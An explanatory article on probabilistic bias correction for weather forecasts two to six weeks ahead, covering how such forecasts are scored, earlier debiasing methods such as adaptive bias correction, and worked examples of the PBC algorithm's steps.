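# Probabilistic bias correction for weather forecasts two to six weeks ahead

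## Forecasts two to six weeks ahead and how they are scored

Probabilistic bias correction (PBC) is a machine-learning method that corrects systematic errors in existing weather models' forecasts two to six weeks ahead. Thirteen researchers introduced it in *Nature* on 14 October 2026. The first authors are Hannah Guan of Harvard College and Soukayna Mouatadid of the University of Toronto. The corresponding authors are Judah Cohen, a climatologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Lester Mackey, who works on statistical machine learning at Microsoft. According to Lapointe (2026), in *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*, Cohen credits Mackey with the original idea of using machine learning to reduce forecasting models' errors, and the two have worked on it for more than a decade. Their co-authors come from Microsoft, the mathematics institute IMPA in Rio de Janeiro, Rhiza Research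 in Oakland, California, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is the usual benchmark at this range.

Probabilistic bias correction (PBC) compares a model's past forecasts with the weather that followed, learns where the model's probabilities tend to be wrong, and adjusts new forecasts accordingly. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* that PBC improved forecasts from both ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model. Their PBC-based entry took first place for every variable and lead time in the first season of a real-time contest that ECMWF launched in 2025.

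### What a subseasonal forecast states

A subseasonal forecast covers the period from two to six weeks ahead and gives the chance that a whole week will be warmer, colder, wetter or drier than normal for the place and time of year. For example, it might give a 30% chance that a given week in December will rank among the warmest fifth of such weeks, compared with the 20% expected from past years alone. ECMWF presents its forecasts for this range mainly as Monday-to-Sunday averages, to avoid offering "unsupportable detail on individual days".

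The familiar ten-day forecast is more detailed than a subseasonal one, and at ECMWF it comes from a separate system. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* describes that system as running four times a day, out to 15 days at most, on a 9 km grid. The subseasonal system runs once a day, out to 46 days, on a coarser 36 km grid. The two have the same structure and physics, but ECMWF's *Sub-seasonal range forecasts* warns users to treat their output as coming from different models. Seasonal forecasts reach up to seven months ahead and describe averages over one to three months, as ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on long-range prediction explains, and they work because the ocean, the ice and parts of the land change more slowly than the air above them.

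A subseasonal forecast relies partly on the state of the atmosphere on the day of the forecast and partly on slower influences from the ocean, the land surface, and sometimes the stratosphere. ECMWF's *Sub-seasonal-range forecasts* lists all of these as sources of predictability. None of them is strong at this range. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, which makes the initial state less informative, and the slower influences show best in averages over a month or a season.

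People whose decisions take weeks to carry out need these forecasts. *Subseasonal Climate Forecasting*, a page by Microsoft's research team, lists water allocation, wildfire management, and drought and flood mitigation as tasks that fall between the ten-day forecast and the seasonal one. Farmers and energy companies have similar needs. In *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, Winn (2026) cites three winter storms in Texas in February 2021 that led to a collapse of the energy supply and at least 246 deaths; with more notice, officials could have brought more natural gas to the areas that lost supply. In Kenya, seasonal forecasts failed to predict the disastrous floods of 2018, but subseasonal rainfall forecasts gave a clear warning in time to prepare, according to earlier research recounted by Guan and colleagues.

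### Models, ensembles and the record of past weather

These forecasts come from dynamical models, which solve the physical equations of the atmosphere and ocean, and AI models, which learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow from another. Leading models of both kinds advance in time steps, each step starting from the result of the last, so small errors can build up into large ones over several weeks. Rainfall forecasts are affected most, because rainfall depends on several parts of a model at once and varies sharply from place to place.

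Some of that error is random, and some of it recurs. The recurring part is called bias, and PBC targets it. For example, if a model runs too warm over the same region every March, a forecaster who knows about the bias can subtract it.

A single model run gives little information about a week so far ahead, so forecasting centres run a model many times from slightly different starting points or settings. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. ECMWF's subseasonal ensemble has had 101 members since June 2023: one control run and 100 runs with perturbed initial states and model physics. The raw forecast probability of an outcome is the share of members that predict it. If 30 members out of 100 put a week in the warmest fifth of the historical range, the probability of that outcome is 30%.

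ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting calls a forecast reliable if events given a 70% chance happen in 70% of such cases. Nobody can judge this from one forecast, and even a year of real-time forecasts is a small sample. Forecasting centres therefore also produce hindcasts, which are forecasts made with today's model for past dates. For each start date, ECMWF runs an 11-member ensemble from the same calendar day in each of the last 20 years, according to its *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate*. That gives 220 simulations of past weather, enough to estimate the model's typical errors at that time of year.

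The standard of comparison throughout is climatology, the distribution of past weather for a given place and date. Guan and colleagues build it from 20 years of observations. From each year they take the week that starts on the target's calendar date and the weeks that start two and four days before and after it, which gives 100 weekly values for each place. They divide these values at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles into five bins, called quintiles. The climatology forecast gives each quintile a 20% chance for every week and place. Since this forecast needs no model, a model adds value only if it scores better.

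Climatology also has the weakness of being based on past weather. Where the climate has warmed over those 20 years, more than one new week in five will fall in the warmest fifth, and a temperature forecast can gain some skill just by giving warm weeks a higher probability. ECMWF similarly says in its fact sheet on long-range prediction that climatology may stop being a good guide as the climate changes.

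Both the cuts and the outcomes come from ERA5, which is treated here as the truth. ERA5 is ECMWF's gridded reconstruction of global weather since 1940, based on a wide range of observations. For recent weeks the competition uses ERA5T, the near-real-time version. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2025) caution in *The AI Weather Quest* that ERA5T may favour forecasting systems whose physics or use of observations resembles ECMWF's own. As a check, the competition also compares forecasts with other global datasets, but these comparisons do not change the ranking.

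### The targets

Guan and colleagues took their targets from that competition, the AI Weather Quest. There are three variables:

- the average temperature over the week, two metres above the ground, over land;
- the total precipitation over the week, over land;
- the average air pressure at sea level over the week, over land and ocean alike.

The grid spacing is 1.5° in latitude and longitude, about 167 km from north to south, so one value may cover both a coast and a mountain range. A cell counts as land if land covers at least half of it. Precipitation scores exclude places so dry that even the threshold for the wettest fifth is zero, because precipitation there cannot be meaningfully divided into five bins.

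Guan and colleagues score forecasts for two periods, week 3 (days 19 to 25) and week 4 (days 26 to 32). The numbering follows the competition's calendar. Teams submit on a Thursday, which is day 1 and belongs to week 0, and the third full Monday-to-Sunday week after that begins on day 19. Guan and colleagues do not score weeks 5 and 6, so their results cover the middle of the range from two to six weeks, and any statement about its far end is an extrapolation.

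### The ranked probability score

A probability other than 0% or 100% is never simply right or wrong, as ECMWF's *Evaluation System* points out in its guide to the competition. What one can measure is how far the probabilities lay from what happened. The ranked probability score (RPS) does this with cumulative probabilities. Number the fifths from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Let $F_k$ be the forecast probability that the week falls in fifth $k$ or any lower one, and let $O_k$ be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Then

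$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (F_k - O_k)^2 .$$

An RPS of zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse. Because the RPS uses cumulative probabilities, it penalizes near misses less than wide ones. A forecast with all its probability in the highest fifth has an RPS of 1 if the second-highest fifth occurs, and 4 if the lowest does.

Suppose a forecast favors warm conditions and gives the five bins, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. Its cumulative values $F_k$ are 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 1, while climatology's are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

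Say the week turns out in the warmest fifth. Then $O_k$ is 0 for the first four bins and 1 for the last, and the forecast's RPS is

$$0.15^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.50^2 + 0.70^2 + 0^2 = 0.8525 .$$

Climatology's RPS is $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.20$, so the forecast did better. If the week falls in the middle fifth instead, $O_k$ is 0 for the first two bins and 1 from the third onwards. The forecast's RPS is then $0.15^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.50^2 + 0.30^2 = 0.4525$, against 0.40 for climatology, so the forecast did slightly worse because it favoured the warmer bins.

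### From error to skill

The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) turns these errors into a comparison with climatology. It adds up the forecast's RPS over all target dates $t$ and grid cells $g$, does the same for climatology, and takes the ratio:

$$\text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{g} w_g\,\text{RPS}_{t,g}}{\sum_{t}\sum_{g} w_g\,\overline{\text{RPS}}_{t,g}} .$$

The bar marks climatology's score. The weight $w_g$ is the cosine of the cell's latitude, because cells on such a grid shrink towards the poles. An RPSS of 1 is perfect, 0 equals climatology, and a negative value means the historical averages would have scored better.

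For the two invented weeks together, the formula gives $1 - (0.8525 + 0.4525)/(1.20 + 0.40)$, or about 0.18. Scored separately, the weeks have an RPSS of 0.29 and −0.13, which average 0.08. ECMWF pools the errors before taking the ratio because it considers an average of weekly scores a less meaningful comparison. Pooling gives more weight to weeks in which climatology did badly, which are the weeks that ended in an outer fifth.

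For a single yes-or-no event, such as a week of extreme rain, the Brier skill score (BSS) makes the same comparison with one probability in place of five. If $p$ is the forecast probability of the event, $c$ its climatological probability, and $o$ is 1 or 0 according to whether it happened, then

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum w\,(p - o)^2}{\sum w\,(c - o)^2} ,$$

again with sums over dates and cells and the same weights. Guan and colleagues define extremes as values above the 95th percentile or below the 5th, so $c$ is 0.05. Rare events keep this score low even for a good forecast. Imagine 100 occasions on which a forecast triples the chance of an extreme week, from 5% to 15%, and suppose it is exactly right, so that the extreme occurs 15 times. The forecast's squared errors add up to 12.75 and climatology's to 13.75, which makes a BSS of about 0.07.

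### What a score of 0.05 to 0.10 means

Actual scores at this range are low. Over 2016–2024, ECMWF's model, after the centre's routine correction, had an RPSS of roughly 0.06 to 0.11 for temperature and pressure, and close to zero for precipitation. Most other centres do worse. Talib and colleagues scored six operational dynamical models on forecasts from July 2024 to June 2025 and found that only two, ECMWF's and Canada's, consistently beat climatology. Skill fell from week 3 to week 4, and precipitation was the hardest variable to forecast. Small ensembles caused part of the deficit, because probabilities from few members are noisy and the noise adds to the squared error. When Talib and colleagues adjusted for ensemble size, which the competition does not do, the Korean and Japanese models also beat climatology for temperature and pressure, but most models still did not beat it for precipitation.

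The pooled score of 0.18 in the invented example looks far better than any of these because it comes from two weeks that happened to suit the forecast, one in the warmest fifth and one in the middle fifth. A fair test needs all five outcomes, in the proportions in which they really occur.

| Fifth that occurs | Forecast probability | RPS of forecast | RPS of climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 0.15 | 1.5525 | 1.20 |
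| Second | 0.15 | 0.8525 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.4525 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.4525 | 0.60 |
| Warmest | 0.30 | 0.8525 | 1.20 |

Suppose the forecast is perfectly reliable, so that over many such weeks the warmest fifth occurs 30% of the time, the coldest 15%, and so on. Its average RPS is then 0.7975 and climatology's is 0.83, which gives an RPSS of about 0.04. A forecast that correctly raises the chance of a very warm week from 20% to 30% therefore scores below the typical range. A perfectly reliable forecast of the same shape would need to give the warmest fifth a probability of about 31% to reach 0.05, and about 36% to reach 0.10. A global score also combines places where the forecast has considerable skill with places where it has almost none. Talib and colleagues, for example, found more temperature skill in the tropics than at middle and high latitudes.

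A score of 0.05 to 0.10 therefore means a modest but real shift in the odds. Forecasts with this score may be useful to someone who makes the same kind of decision many times, such as a grid operator or reservoir manager, but not for predicting what will happen in a particular week.

The same arithmetic shows that a small change in the probabilities can double a score that is near zero. A second reliable forecast might give the warmest fifth 35% instead of 30%, with 12.5% in each of the two coldest fifths and 20% in each of the other two. Its long-run RPSS is about 0.087, more than twice the first forecast's 0.039, but someone who bet on the warmest fifth each time would win 35 weeks in 100 instead of 30. The score rises this fast because it grows roughly with the square of the shift away from climatology.

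In press accounts, Lapointe and Winn both blurred this distinction by writing that PBC had doubled a model's accuracy. In Guan and colleagues' figures for ECMWF's AI model, the average RPSS doubled from 0.03, so the squared error of the probabilities fell from about 97% of climatology's to about 94%.

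## Earlier ways of correcting a forecast model's errors

Forecasting centres already correct bias as a matter of routine, by a simpler method than PBC. All such methods have to separate bias from random error. Write the error of one past forecast as

$$e = b + \varepsilon ,$$

where $b$ is the bias for that place, season and lead time, and $\varepsilon$ is the random error, which averages out to zero. Over many past forecasts the average error therefore approaches $b$. Past errors give no information about the next $\varepsilon$, and an ensemble can only show how large it is likely to be.

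Estimating $b$ takes a lot of data. If the random error is typically 3 °C, an average over 20 forecasts, one per year, is uncertain by about $3/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.7 °C. Adding forecasts from neighbouring weeks reduces this uncertainty but mixes different times of year, and the bias changes with the season. ECMWF's *SEAS5 user guide* (2017), written for the centre's seasonal model, reports that bias also varies with region and lead time. According to the guide, the bias can be as large as the year-to-year variation in a season's average weather, so it can make a warm season look cold.

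### How small errors become large biases

Suppose a model loses slightly too much heat, so that it cools by 0.002 °C too much every simulated hour. After one day the error is 0.05 °C, too small to notice. By day 22, the middle of week 3, it has reached about 1 °C.

A forecast starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and then moves towards the climate the model would produce if left to run on its own, which differs somewhat from the real one. Forecasters call this movement drift. *Physical analysis of the model drift in decadal forecasting* defines it as the sequence of physical processes by which a model "adjusts back to its own biased mean climate state". The bias in week 1 is therefore a poor guide to the bias in week 4, so each lead time needs its own correction.

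### ECMWF's routine correction

Hindcasts supply the data, because they drift in the same way as the real-time forecast. ECMWF does not subtract an average error from each member. It counts the members against the quintile thresholds of the model's own past climate, and not against those of past observations as in a raw forecast. Guan and colleagues reproduced the procedure as follows:

1. Take the hindcasts for nine dates around the target date, at the same lead time as the forecast. With 220 simulations for each date, this gives 1,980 weekly values for each grid cell.
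2. Divide these values at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles.
3. Count the share of today's ensemble members that fall below each threshold.

In symbols, with $M$ members $\hat{y}_m$ and model thresholds $q_k^{\text{model}}$, the cumulative forecast probability is

$$F_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\hat{y}_m < q_k^{\text{model}}\right] ,$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the member is below the threshold and 0 if it is not. ECMWF roughly doubled the frequency of its hindcasts in upgrades in 2023 and 2024, which defines the model's climate more precisely.

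In an invented example, the observed thresholds at one place for a certain week are 8.0, 9.5, 10.5 and 12.0 °C. The model always runs exactly 1 °C too cold, so its hindcasts have thresholds of 7.0, 8.5, 9.5 and 11.0 °C. Ten ensemble members forecast 6.4, 7.6, 8.8, 9.2, 9.7, 10.2, 10.8, 11.2, 11.6 and 12.5 °C.

| Fifth | Raw: share of members, observed thresholds | Debiased: share of members, model thresholds |
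|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 20% | 10% |
| Middle | 20% | 20% |
| Fourth | 30% | 30% |
| Warmest | 10% | 30% |

The raw forecast gives a very warm week half its climatological probability, while the debiased forecast, made from the same ten runs, gives it one and a half times its climatological probability. Adding 1 °C to every member would have given the same result here. Using percentiles has an advantage when the model's climate is also too narrow or too wide, because the outer thresholds then move by different amounts from the inner ones.

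### What routine debiasing cannot fix

The procedure compares the model only with itself, without checking whether each hindcast matched the weather that followed. The thresholds would be the same even if the model had put all its warm weeks in the wrong years. The procedure therefore doesn't correct overconfidence. For example, if the warmest fifth occurs only 35% of the time when 60% of the members fall in it, the debiased forecast will still give it a 60% probability.

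An average correction also misses biases that depend on the state of the climate. *Different types of drifts in two seasonal forecast systems* (Hermanson, Ren and colleagues, 2017) linked drift to the El Niño cycle, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. For example, a model might run 2.5 °C too cold in El Niño years, which make up a quarter of the record, and 0.5 °C too cold in all others. On average, it would be 1 °C too cold. Adding 1 °C to every forecast would leave it 1.5 °C too cold in El Niño years and make it 0.5 °C too warm in the rest.

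Magnusson (2015), in *Model climate diagnostics*, considers a mean error fairly easy to correct afterwards, but finds it much harder to correct errors in how weather in one place relates to weather in another. A model may produce the right number of wet weeks in a region but link them to the wrong wind pattern. Its forecasts would then be poor even though its thresholds needed no correction.

### The Subseasonal Forecast Rodeo

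The group behind PBC began by building its own forecasts for a US government contest. The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages much of the water supply in the western states, launched the contest in December 2016 with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and other agencies. According to the bureau's *Sub-Seasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo Symposium*, teams submitted forecasts every other week for a year. The contest had four categories, covering temperature and precipitation in the western United States for weeks 3–4 and weeks 5–6.

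Six teams competed in the year-long contest for up to $800,000 in prizes. Teams beat the benchmark forecasts in all four categories, and three teams met every condition for a prize, according to the official notice, *Sub-Seasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo Winners Announced*. Lester Mackey, Judah Cohen and Paulo Orenstein, who later co-wrote the PBC paper, won $200,000 with Jessica Hwang and Ernest Fraenkel as Team StillLearning. Team Salient won the largest prize, $250,000.

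*Improving Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* describes how Team StillLearning averaged the forecasts of two regression models with the debiased forecast of CFSv2, the main US dynamical model at this range. One regression model used many kinds of weather measurements and dynamical forecasts, and discarded the predictors that did not help. The other used only the past record of the variable being forecast, in which it looked for similar periods. In tests over 2011–2018, the combination improved on debiased CFSv2 by 40–50% for temperature and 129–169% for precipitation. It did better than any of the three forecasts alone because the physics-based and learned forecasts had different strengths. The group's next method was built around the dynamical model.

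### Adaptive bias correction

That method was adaptive bias correction (ABC), which Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues described in *Adaptive bias correction for improved subseasonal forecasting* (*Nature Communications*, 2023). Five of the paper's seven authors later worked on PBC. ABC is the plain average of three small models, which learn only from past temperature, precipitation and forecasts.

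Dynamical++ is a more flexible form of routine debiasing. It averages the dynamical model's forecasts over several recent issue dates and, for weeks 3–4, sometimes over several lead times. It then adds the average gap between observations and forecasts on similar dates in the past:

$$\text{corrected forecast} = \bar{f} + \text{average of }(y - \bar{f})\text{ over similar past dates} .$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the averaged forecast and $y$ is the observation. Dynamical++ chooses which dates count as similar, whereas routine debiasing fixes them in advance. It can use only the same calendar day in past years, or all days within 14, 28 or 35 days of it, and it can average between 1 and 42 issue dates. For weeks 3–4, these choices give 80 settings. For each new forecast, Dynamical++ uses the setting with the smallest error over the previous three years, which is the "adaptive" part of the name.

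Climatology++ forecasts a typical past value for the time of year, without using the dynamical model. It chooses in the same way how many days around the date to include. For temperature, it can also choose between the full record and the last 29 years, which helps where the climate has warmed.

Persistence++ fits a separate linear regression at each grid point:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 y_{\text{recent}} + \beta_3 y_{\text{earlier}} + \beta_4 \bar{f} .$$

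Its inputs are climatology $c$, the dynamical forecast and two past observations, which for weeks 3–4 are the two-week values that began 30 and 45 days before the target period. The fitted weights reflect how useful each input was in the past. Unlike a fixed offset, the regression can correct a model whose forecasts swing too far from normal at some location, by giving them a weight below 1 and so pulling the forecast back towards climatology.

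### The US test

Mouatadid and colleagues tested ABC at 376 grid points across the contiguous United States, over 2018–2021. The forecasts covered average temperature and total precipitation over weeks 3–4 (days 15 to 28) and weeks 5–6 (days 29 to 42). Each forecast used models trained only on data available on the day it was issued.

The score came from the Rodeo and differs from the RPSS. It measures how well the map of forecast departures from normal matches the observed one:

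$$\text{skill} = \frac{\sum_g (\hat{y}_g - c_g)(y_g - c_g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g (\hat{y}_g - c_g)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_g (y_g - c_g)^2}} ,$$

where $\hat{y}_g$ is the forecast at grid point $g$, $y_g$ the observation, and $c_g$ the 1981–2010 average. A score of 1 means that the patterns match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. If three places turn out 2 °C above, 1 °C above and 1 °C below normal, and the forecast had them 1 °C above, at normal and 1 °C above, the score is 0.29. Doubling all the forecast departures would leave it at 0.29, because the score ignores their overall size. Like the RPSS, it also gives some credit for forecasting long-term warming, here relative to 1981–2010.

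ABC raised the temperature skill of raw ECMWF forecasts by 60–90%, from baselines of 0.18–0.25, and their precipitation skill by 40–69%, from baselines of 0.11–0.15. Debiased ECMWF is the fairer baseline, since users normally see corrected forecasts. ABC improved on its precipitation skill by as much as 70%, from a baseline of 0.11. ABC also beat three other published corrections, including a neural network. The best of them had a temperature skill of 0.25 when applied to ECMWF's forecasts, and ABC's was 37% higher.

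Weaker models gained more from correction. CFSv2's temperature skill rose by 109–289% and its precipitation skill by 165–253%, and several corrected models came close to ECMWF. Mouatadid and colleagues took this as a sign that systematic error explains much of the difference between models. But some of the convergence comes from the method itself, because Climatology++ contributes the same forecast whichever dynamical model ABC corrects.

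CFSv2's average temperature bias shrank from −1.2 °C to −0.18 °C, but the average bias of ECMWF's precipitation forecasts, which were too dry in the Southeast, shrank only from −8.1 mm to −6.2 mm. ECMWF's precipitation skill still rose considerably, so most of that gain probably came from better patterns rather than a smaller average error. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that the remaining bias may reflect recent regional changes in climate, which a correction trained on the past cannot fully capture.

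All these results are for one country. Wu and Ji (2026), in *Adaptive bias correction for subseasonal temperature forecasting in East Asia*, have since applied the approach to another region.

### Finding the more reliable forecasts

Mouatadid and colleagues also looked for conditions, known on the day a forecast is issued, in which ABC was especially likely to beat debiased ECMWF. They considered 13, including the month, sea-surface temperatures, sea ice, large-scale pressure patterns and the phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a belt of tropical rain that travels east around the globe. They used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among members of a team, to estimate how much each condition contributed to ABC's advantage in each past forecast. They then identified the states of each condition that helped most often. For precipitation in weeks 3–4, these included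 four of the eight phases of the Madden–Julian oscillation.

More favourable conditions at once meant a larger advantage, as Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, show for precipitation in weeks 3–4:

| Favourable conditions | Share of forecasts | ABC skill | Debiased ECMWF skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 100% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
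| 2 or more | 81% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 4 or more | 32% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 6 or more | 6% | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Up to four conditions, the gap widens mainly because the debiased ECMWF forecast gets worse. The correction therefore helps most on these dates, though the weather is not always easier to predict then.

The best rule was to use ABC when at least two conditions were favourable and debiased ECMWF otherwise. Its overall skill, calculated from the unrounded figures, was about 0.23, against 0.21 for using ABC every time. On the fifth of dates with fewer than two favourable conditions, debiased ECMWF scored about 0.24 and ABC about 0.15. Mouatadid and colleagues chose both the favourable conditions and the cutoff of two using the same forecasts on which they scored the rule, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new forecasts.

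### One number instead of probabilities

ABC's main limit is that it corrects only a single best estimate of temperature or rainfall. A reservoir manager who needs the chance of a very wet week cannot get it from that estimate alone.

Mouatadid and colleagues got around this by making two copies of the ECMWF ensemble. They shifted every member of one copy by the amount Dynamical++ had changed the ensemble average, did the same to the other with Persistence++, and added the Climatology++ forecast. With 51 members per copy, this gave 103 values, which they counted to calculate probabilities. These probabilities scored better than those from raw ECMWF forecasts and from two standard corrections. But shifting all members equally doesn't change how far apart they are, so if an ensemble is overconfident because its members agree too closely, each shifted copy is too. Mouatadid and colleagues wrote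 that a method should ideally optimize a probabilistic score directly, and PBC does this by correcting the probabilities.

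## How probabilistic bias correction works

The probabilities in a forecast over five quintiles come down to four numbers for each place and week: the chances that the week stays below the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of past weather. PBC corrects each of these numbers in two different ways and averages the results. The algorithm, which Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) set out in *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, has five steps:

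1. Count the ensemble members below each threshold to get the four probabilities.
2. Apply Debias++, which removes the average error of past probabilities for that place and time of year.
3. Apply Persistence++ to the original forecast. This is a regression that combines the forecast with climatology and two earlier weeks of observed weather.
4. Make sure that neither set of corrected probabilities decreases from one threshold to the next.
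5. Average the two sets.

Each combination of variable, lead time and grid cell has its own correction, which does not use the forecasts for neighbouring cells.

In a hypothetical example, a forecasting centre issues a rainfall forecast on Thursday 20 March 2025 for week 3, Monday 7 to Sunday 13 April. At one place, 55% of the ensemble members stay below the 80th percentile, so the forecast gives a 45% chance of a week in the wettest fifth, more than twice the climatological 20%.

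### Turning the ensemble into probabilities

The starting probability, $F(k)$, is the share of ensemble members that fall below the $k$th threshold. PBC calculates the same share for the hindcasts of the past 20 years, using the thresholds for each hindcast's date. It pairs each probability with the outcome $O_t(k)$, which is 1 if the week's observed value was below the threshold and 0 if it was not. Both corrections use these pairs as training data.

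The record also reflects warming. If only 74% of its weeks stayed below the 80th percentile for their date, a correction fitted to those outcomes will move the forecast towards 74%, while the climatology forecast stays at 80%.

Debias++ always starts from the observed thresholds. Persistence++ does so only for ECMWF's precipitation forecasts and for PoET, a neural network that corrects the ECMWF ensemble. In all other cases, Persistence++ counts the ensemble members against the model's own thresholds, so its starting forecast has already had the routine correction.

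Test results support making an exception for precipitation. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, who entered the AI Weather Quest as team LP, gave a presentation in ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). Team LP counted the members of ECMWF's ensemble against both kinds of threshold, and the observed thresholds gave clearly better rainfall probabilities.

### Debias++

Debias++ compares how often a model has predicted an outcome with how often that outcome occurred, and adds the average difference to the new forecast:

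$$D(k) = F(k) + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\left(O_t(k) - F_t(k)\right) .$$

Here $S$ is the set of dates in the last 20 years that fall near the target's calendar date, and $|S|$ is the number of those dates. In the invented example, the model gave an average chance of 70% that the week would stay below the 80th percentile, but 80% of the weeks did, so the model has predicted very wet weeks too often. The average gap is 0.10, so Debias++ raises the forecast from 0.55 to 0.65. The algorithm sets any corrected probability below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

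"Near" means within 14, 28 or 35 days. A wider window gives a steadier average but mixes in weather from other parts of the season. The outcome at the 80th percentile is 1 about four times in five, so its standard deviation is 0.4. A window of 14 days on either side holds about four separate weeks a year, or 80 in 20 years, so chance makes the average uncertain by about $0.4/\sqrt{80}$, or 0.045. A window of 35 days on either side holds about 200 weeks in 20 years, which reduces the uncertainty to about 0.03. Both uncertainties are somewhat too low, because successive weeks tend to resemble each other.

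For each new forecast, Debias++ finds the window that would have given the lowest average RPS over the previous three years and uses it for the whole map.

The algorithm can also average the forecasts that a model issued for the same week on several successive dates, as ABC did. But Guan and colleagues used only one issue date in every setting, which left three settings to choose from, far fewer than ABC had.

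Like routine debiasing, Debias++ does not correct overconfidence. If a model's probabilities are right on average but too extreme in individual weeks, Debias++ leaves them unchanged.

### Persistence++

Persistence++ can correct such a model, because it compares each past forecast with the weather that followed. It calculates the new probability as a weighted sum of five inputs:

$$P(k) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_{t}(k) + \beta_2 O_{t-\ell-6}(k) + \beta_3 O_{t-2\ell-5}(k) + \beta_4 F(k) .$$

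The date $t$ is the first day of the target week. Counting the issue date as day 1, $\ell$ is the number of that day, which is 19 for week 3 and 26 for week 4. $C_t(k)$ is climatology, here the share of the past 20 years in which the week beginning on the same calendar date stayed below the threshold.

The two terms with $O$ are outcomes of earlier weeks. The index $t-\ell-6$ marks the start of the last full week before the issue date, and $t-2\ell-5$ marks a week that began $\ell-1$ days before that one. For forecasts issued on 20 March 2025 the dates are as follows:

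| | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Target week | 7–13 April | 14–20 April |
| More recent observed week | 13–19 March | 13–19 March |
| Earlier observed week | 23 February–1 March | 16–22 February |

In the invented case, the week of 13–19 March was in the wettest fifth, so its outcome is 0. The earlier week was not, so its outcome is 1. With invented weights, the sum is:

| Input | Value | Weight | Product |
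|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Climatology | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Week of 13–19 March | 0 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Week of 23 February–1 March | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model forecast | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Corrected probability | | | 0.66 |

The week of 13–19 March was wet. If it had been drier, the resulting chance of a wet week would have been 6 percentage points lower, at 0.72.

Persistence++ fits the real weights by ordinary least squares. For each grid cell and threshold, it chooses the five weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between $P$ and the outcomes over all training dates, whatever the time of year. The RPS adds up the same squared differences over the thresholds, so the regression minimizes the competition's error measure on past data.

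The weight on the model forecast corrects overconfidence. For example, a model might give the wettest fifth a 20% chance on average, which is correct, but a very wet week might follow only 35% of the time when the model gives it a 60% chance. The model's probability that rainfall stays at or below the 80th percentile is then 0.80 on average, but 0.40 in the confident cases, where it should be 0.65. Debias++ would change nothing because there is no average gap. A regression on the forecast alone could use a constant of 0.50 and a weight of 0.375, which changes 0.40 to 0.65 and leaves 0.80 unchanged.

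Much of the training record consists of hindcasts, which have far fewer members than ECMWF's current forecasts. With 11 members, chance alone moves a probability near 0.80 by about 0.12, compared with 0.04 for 101 members. Least squares gives a noisy input less weight, so Persistence++ probably somewhat underweights the larger ensemble.

### Keeping the probabilities in order

Both corrections treat the four thresholds separately, so the resulting probabilities may contradict each other. Suppose Debias++ gives the example week probabilities of 0.18, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.65 of staying below the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles. Any week below the 40th percentile is also below the 60th, so the third probability should be at least as large as the second. Subtracting the second from the third gives the middle fifth an impossible probability of −3%.

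PBC repairs this with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing series closest to a given one, measured by the sum of squared changes. It replaces neighbouring values that are out of order with their average, repeating this until none are. Here, 0.42 and 0.39 both become 0.405, and the other two values stay the same.

This step can never worsen the RPS, whatever the weather turns out to be. If the four probabilities are treated as the coordinates of a point, the RPS is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The valid forecasts form a convex region, because the average of two non-decreasing series is also non-decreasing. All five possible outcomes lie in this region, because each is a series of zeros followed by ones.

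Let $x$ be the invalid forecast, $p$ the nearest valid one and $o$ any of the outcomes. At $p$, the angle between the directions to $x$ and to $o$ must be at least 90°. If it were smaller, a short step from $p$ towards $o$ would stay inside the region and come closer to $x$, so $p$ would not be the nearest valid point. It follows that

$$\lVert x-o\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert x-p\rVert^2 + \lVert p-o\rVert^2 .$$

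Moving from $x$ to $p$ therefore lowers the RPS by at least $\lVert x-p\rVert^2$. In the example, the RPS falls by 0.03 if the week ends up in the middle fifth, whose uncorrected probability was negative, and by 0.00045 if it ends up in any other fifth. If the probabilities are already in order, nothing changes.

The same reasoning applies to setting probabilities above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0. A value of 1.05 is farther from both possible outcomes, 0 and 1, than a value of 1 is.

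### Averaging the two corrections

The final forecast is the plain average of the two corrected series. In the invented example, Debias++ gives 0.65 and Persistence++ gives 0.66, so PBC gives 0.655. The chance of a week in the wettest fifth therefore falls from 45% to 34.5%, still well above the climatological 20%.

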